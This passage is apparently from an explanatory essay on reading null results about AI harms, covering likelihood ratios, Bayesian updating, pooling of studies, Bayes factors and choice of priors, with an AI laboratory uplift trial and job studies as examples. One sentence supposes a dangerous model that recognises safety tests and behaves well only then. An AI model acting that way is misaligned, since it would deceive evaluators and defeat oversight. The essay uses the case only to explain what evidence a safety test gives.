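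The formula gives unrealistically small ratios for very precise studies. Narrow had more than 99.99% power to detect a 3% fall, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.00003. That number isn't usable, because it is correct only if the comparison was sound. If there was a 10% chance that something like a rise in interest rates would have hidden the fall, the likelihood ratio can't go below about 0.1, however many payroll records the team adds.

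The significance threshold also affects how far a null result should change a belief. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials of how AI affects people, sets a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but also makes "no significant effect" weaker evidence of safety. A study with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% power at the 0.5% level, so a null result would lower a 50% belief in the harm to 33% instead of 17%. The guidelines also emphasise effect sizes and confidence intervals, which don't depend on the threshold.

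### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A null result from any test with some ability to detect a harm is at least slight evidence against that harm, because the likelihood ratio of a null is below 1 whenever the test's power is above the 5% significance level. The slogan that Altman and Bland made famous, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is therefore false if taken literally.

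Anyone who would take a significant result as evidence of harm must take a null as evidence against it, though perhaps very weak evidence. This follows even without the formula, because a reader's belief before a study has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the laboratory example, the reader starts with a 50% belief in harm. A significant result, expected about 20% of the time, would raise that belief to 88%, and a null, expected the other 80% of the time, would lower it to 40%. The weighted average is 50%, which matches the starting belief.

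Philosophers have discussed this with examples from evolution. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence that they don't, but very weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. If searchers had a 1% chance of finding the fossil under common ancestry and no chance otherwise, a failed search would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for common ancestry. On this view, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a reasonable exaggeration of the claim that absence of evidence is usually *weak* evidence of absence.

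A null result should leave a belief unchanged only if the result was equally likely whether the belief was true or false. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. His catch would have looked the same whether or not small fish existed, so it is no evidence about them. Similarly, passing a safety test is no evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would always recognise the test and behave well.

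Another charitable reading of the slogan is that nobody can calculate the probabilities objectively. Nobody knows how likely searchers were to have found a particular fossil by now. Likewise, when investigators report no conclusive evidence that AI swung an election, nobody knows how likely they were to have found such evidence if it had. This is much less of a problem for a trial with a published design, because critics and defenders can both calculate its power to detect any harm they specify.

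### Updating on the estimate

An estimate of exactly zero and one that just missed the threshold are both called "not significant", so a reader who knows the estimate should use it.

When estimates follow a bell curve, the probability of getting a particular estimate, if the true effect is d, is proportional to

e^(−z²/2), where z = (estimate − d)/SE

Narrow estimated a fall in employment of 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the comparison was sound, the likelihood ratio of a 3% fall to no effect is 0.000006. For a 1% fall the ratio is 1, because 1% is as far from the estimate as zero is. For a 0.5% fall it is 1.65, so Narrow's null result is slight evidence for a fall of that size. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value favours "no effect" only over effects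 that fit the data worse.

In the laboratory trial, the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, which is stronger evidence against a benefit than the null result alone. The likelihood ratio for a doubling of the odds is about 0.4 instead of 0.67, so a 50% belief in a doubling falls to just under 30% instead of 40%.

Comparing two exact values is still artificial, since nobody thinks that AI must either double the odds or do nothing. A more realistic prior spreads belief over many possible effects. For the laboratory trial, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, so that doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. On this scale the trial's ratio of 0.79 is −0.24, with a standard error of 0.61. If the prior is also a bell curve, the updated estimate is an average of the prior and the data, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (one divided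 by its variance):

updated mean = (prior mean/prior SD² + estimate/SE²) / (1/prior SD² + 1/SE²)

updated SD = 1/√(1/prior SD² + 1/SE²)

The forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it imply a ratio of 2.25, or 0.81 on the log scale. Suppose a reader starts with that estimate and, for illustration, an SD of 0.5. The precisions are 1/0.5² = 4 for the prior and 1/0.61² = 2.7 for the trial, so the updated mean is (4 × 0.81 − 2.7 × 0.24)/6.7, or 0.39, which is a ratio of about 1.5. A sceptical reader might start at a ratio of 1, with an SD of 0.3.

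| | Forecasters' prior | After the trial | Sceptical prior | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the ratio | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.8 to 6.0 | 0.7 to 3.2 | 0.56 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.6 |
| Chance that AI helps at all | 95% | 84% | 50% | 43% |
| Chance that AI at least doubles success | 59% | 22% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Chance that AI at least triples success | 28% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

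The trial nearly rules out that mid-2025 models tripled novices' success. A reader who gave that better than a one in four chance should now give it about one in thirty, while the sceptic already thought it unlikely. The trial leaves open whether the models doubled novices' success or helped at all. On those questions, a reader's conclusion still depends mostly on the prior, which has 60% of the weight in the first calculation and 81% in the second. If a trial ten times as large had found the same ratio, the two readers would have ended at 0.90 and 0.85, and both would have practically ruled out a doubling.

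Hong and colleagues' model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, close to the 1.5 here. Someone who takes 1.32 as a prior and then updates on the 5.2% and 6.6% counts the same nine successful participants twice.

### How forecasters changed their minds

The forecasts come from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and the risk of a major outbreak. They repeated the survey three months later, once the respondents knew the results, so this arithmetic can be compared with how much their forecasts changed.

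| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. That is true of the success rates, but the virologists' forecasts imply the ratio closest to the actual one. The groups were also small. Parry and colleagues tested some differences between a group and the other forecasters and found none significant, and the ranking held in a little over 75% of simulated resamplings.

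The trial refuted the forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but it is much weaker evidence against the forecast ratio. If the true ratio followed the forecasters' prior in the earlier table, a trial of this size would give an observed ratio of 0.79 or less about one time in eleven.

For the outbreak question, forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% after. Of the 65 forecasters who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 made no change and 9 raised it, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most revised their estimates down slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

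A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.67, the same as for a bare null result at 36% power. The match is a coincidence, because the trial is only indirect evidence about outbreaks. It didn't test most of the steps between a novice's success in a laboratory and an epidemic, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI. The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions show how much this weakens the evidence. They put the outbreak risk at about 0.3% if only 5% of people in a future trial succeeded, and at 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Someone who used these figures and gave a large benefit a 50% chance would put the risk at 0.5%. If a null result then lowered that chance to 30%, the risk would fall only to 0.42%.

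The forecasters' median fell proportionally more than that. They had a second reason to lower their estimates, because novices without AI had also done much worse than they expected. The survey can't separate the trial's influence from that of other events in those three months, or from the effect of forecasters seeing each other's predictions before answering again. Their estimates of outbreak risk were closer together in the second survey, but this may reflect conformity as well as evidence.

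An earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity a similar question. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people was also 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Conditional forecasts like these are valuable because people commit to changing their minds before they know whether they will like the result. Righetti, in his post for METR, recommends registering predictions in advance for a similar reason.

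### Adding up several null results

Suppose five independent teams study whether AI has raised unemployment in exposed occupations. Each estimates a rise of 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 point, so each has a p-value of 0.23. A journalist could truthfully write that none of the five studies found a significant effect.

Averaging the estimates leaves the estimated rise at 1.2 points but divides the standard error by √5, to 0.45. The combined estimate is 2.7 standard errors above zero (p = 0.007), with an interval from 0.3 to 2.1 points. Together, the five nulls are good evidence that unemployment rose. Five null results would be unsurprising if the true rise was 1.2 points, because each study had only 22% power to detect a rise of that size, and all five would find no significant effect about 28% of the time.

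Someone who updates on the verdicts alone will go in the wrong direction. Each null has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.95, or 0.82, for a rise of 1.2 points. Multiplying five of these gives 0.36, which lowers an even belief to 27%. With the estimates, the likelihood ratio is 2.05 for each study and 37 for all five, and an even belief rises to 97%. (This is the most favourable comparison for harm, because 1.2 points is the size that fits the data best. For a rise of 2.4 points, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.)

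Pooling can also strengthen a reassuring result by combining several inconclusive nulls into one bounded null. If all five teams had estimated zero, each interval alone would have included a rise of almost 2 points, but the combined interval would have extended only to 0.9.

Counting verdicts has misled professional replicators as well. In *Replication of "null results"*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) re-examined a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project counted an original null result as successfully replicated if the repeat was also non-significant, and by that rule 11 of 15 succeeded. Pawel and colleagues point out that anyone can pass this test by running a repeat too small to find anything. When they required both studies to exclude effects larger than a generous margin of 0.74 SD, only 4 of the 15 passed.

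Studies usually differ in precision, so analysts weight each one by 1/SE²:

pooled estimate = Σ(estimate/SE²) / Σ(1/SE²), with a standard error of 1/√Σ(1/SE²)

By this rule, Narrow gets 64 times as much weight as Wide. Even if Wide had estimated a 6% fall in employment, the pooled estimate would be a fall of only 0.6%, compared with 0.5% from Narrow alone.

The rule assumes that every study measured the same effect. If the true effect varies between places or models with a standard deviation of τ, analysts add τ² to each study's variance. In the unemployment example, a τ of 1 point raises the pooled standard error from 0.45 to 0.63. The combined result is then 1.9 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. Five studies are too few to estimate τ well, so analysts should try several values.

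Sometimes the effects differ so much that their average would be meaningless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers cannot combine studies with different definitions and outcomes, and gives "uplift" as an example. RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model to the next.

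### Missing studies and shared mistakes

A pooled estimate can be biased if studies are published selectively. Journals tend to prefer significant results, which makes pooled harms look too large. A company that studies its own product has the opposite incentive. Suppose the true harm equals the company's minimum detectable effect, 2.8 standard errors, and the company publishes only null results. The one study in five that fails to detect the harm will on average estimate it at 1.4 standard errors, half its true size. Pooling more of these studies will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

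If readers know that a company would have withheld a significant result, they learn nothing from the fact that its published study is a null. The main remedy is to register studies publicly before they start, so that readers can count the ones that were never published.

Pooling cannot remove a mistake that all the studies share. Suppose each estimate contains the same unknown bias, with an SD of 0.5 points, as well as its own sampling error. For k studies, the uncertainty of the average is

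√(0.5² + SE²/k)

With five studies and a standard error of 1 point, this is 0.67 points. With a hundred studies it is still 0.51, and it never falls below 0.5.

Such overlaps are common in research on AI and jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory used the same government household survey as Eckhardt and Goldschlag, so both pairs largely analysed the same people's answers. Their two null results on unemployment therefore provide little more evidence than one would. The Danish result adds more because it uses different records from a different country and makes comparisons within occupations.

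Uplift trials may share a bias towards finding no effect. As Righetti explains for METR, a trial measures what a model can do combined with how well the participants use it, and real attackers might have longer to learn. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help troubleshoot. If every future trial recruits similar novices and gives them four hours of training, the pooled estimate will be very precise for people like them but may still understate the benefit to more determined people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used AI more did better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this worry.

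### Discounting results from older models

An old null result is still evidence about a new model, but weaker evidence. One way to discount it is to add a term for how much the effect may have changed since the study. The reader whose estimate for mid-2025 models is now 1.5, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.2, might think that newer models have probably raised the ratio by another 50%, with an SD of 0.5 on the log scale. On that scale, adding the expected change to the estimate and its variance to the uncertainty gives a ratio for current models of about 2.2, with a credible interval from 0.6 to 7.6. This is almost exactly the reader's forecast from before the trial, with slightly more uncertainty.

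The size of the discount matters more than the rest of the calculation, but there is little evidence for choosing it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect an increase but does not show how large it would be. The forecasters expected only a slight increase by 2026. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends repeating such studies regularly, which would let researchers measure the change instead of guessing it.

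A reader should discount some null results faster than others. An unemployment figure for 2025 stays correct for 2025 however good the models become, and it goes out of date only as a guide to AI's current effects.

### Bayes factors and the choice of rival

Many researchers summarise a null result with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability under a rival hypothesis. It is an inverted likelihood ratio in which the rival hypothesis covers a range of effects. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is "substantial" evidence for no effect and one above 10 is "strong".

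Critics object that the answer depends on the rival, and they are right. These are the Bayes factors for the laboratory trial's main result, using the same approximation as before:

| Rival hypothesis about the ratio | 95% range of the rival | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1, log SD 0.3 | 0.56 to 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Centred on 2.25, log SD 0.5 | 0.8 to 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Centred on 1, log SD 3 | about 1/360 to 360 | 4.7 |
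| Centred on 1, log SD 10 | about 1 in 300 million to 300 million | 15 |

The last rival hypothesis puts most of its probability on absurd effects, such as a thousandfold increase from a starting rate of 6.6%. It fits the data so badly that nine successful participants seem to provide strong evidence that AI has no effect. A company that wanted a reassuring Bayes factor could get one by choosing a vague rival and could present the vagueness as open-mindedness.

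The Bayes factor's dependence on the rival hypothesis is not a flaw in itself, since the same data can be evidence against a threefold benefit and almost no evidence for or against a benefit of 20%. Pawel and colleagues recommend that people who know the subject specify the rival hypothesis before anyone collects the data. For the cancer experiments they used a standard default, which contains about as much information as a single observation. Such a broad default tends to favour "no effect", yet only 1 of the 15 pairs had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of "no effect" in both studies. This makes their criticism of the original count more convincing.

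A reader also doesn't have to compare the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it isn't. Hardly anyone believes that AI has no effect on anything, and regulators usually want to know how likely a harm is to exceed a given size. The table of updated beliefs gives that probability directly, though it still requires a prior.

### Who chooses the prior

The most common complaint about Bayesian methods is that the prior is arbitrary, so a company can choose a sceptical one and a campaigner can choose an alarming one. The laboratory trial shows that this complaint is serious, because with the same data, the probability that AI had doubled novices' success was 22% under one prior and 0.3% under the other.

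People who decline to choose a prior still use one if they read the trial's 95% interval as the range that probably contains the true ratio. That prior is flat on a log scale, so it treats the ratio as equally likely to lie between 1/100 and 1/50 as between 1 and 2. Someone familiar with chatbots or laboratories would not choose it. Combined with the trial's result, it leaves a 6% chance of a doubling.

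A better answer is to make the prior public and work backwards from the conclusion, so that the argument is about something people can check. Suppose a company says that the trial leaves less than a 5% chance of a doubling. If its prior was as spread out as the forecasters' in the example, it must have started from an expected ratio below about 1.3. Anyone can ask why the company started there when the median superforecaster's predictions implied 2.0. The company might have a good reason to start lower, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science.

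Priors are harder to tailor to a preferred conclusion when people with no stake in the outcome record them before the results are known. Researchers can also publish the estimate and standard error so that readers can apply their own priors, or show the result under several priors. The choice of prior doesn't matter if a sceptic's and an alarmist's lead to the same conclusion.

With more data, people's estimates of the risk of common harms will eventually converge, but their estimates for the rarest and worst harms may not. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If forecasters at 0.005% and 1% had both updated by a likelihood ratio of 0.67, they would have moved to about 0.003% and 0.7%, still a factor of 200 apart.
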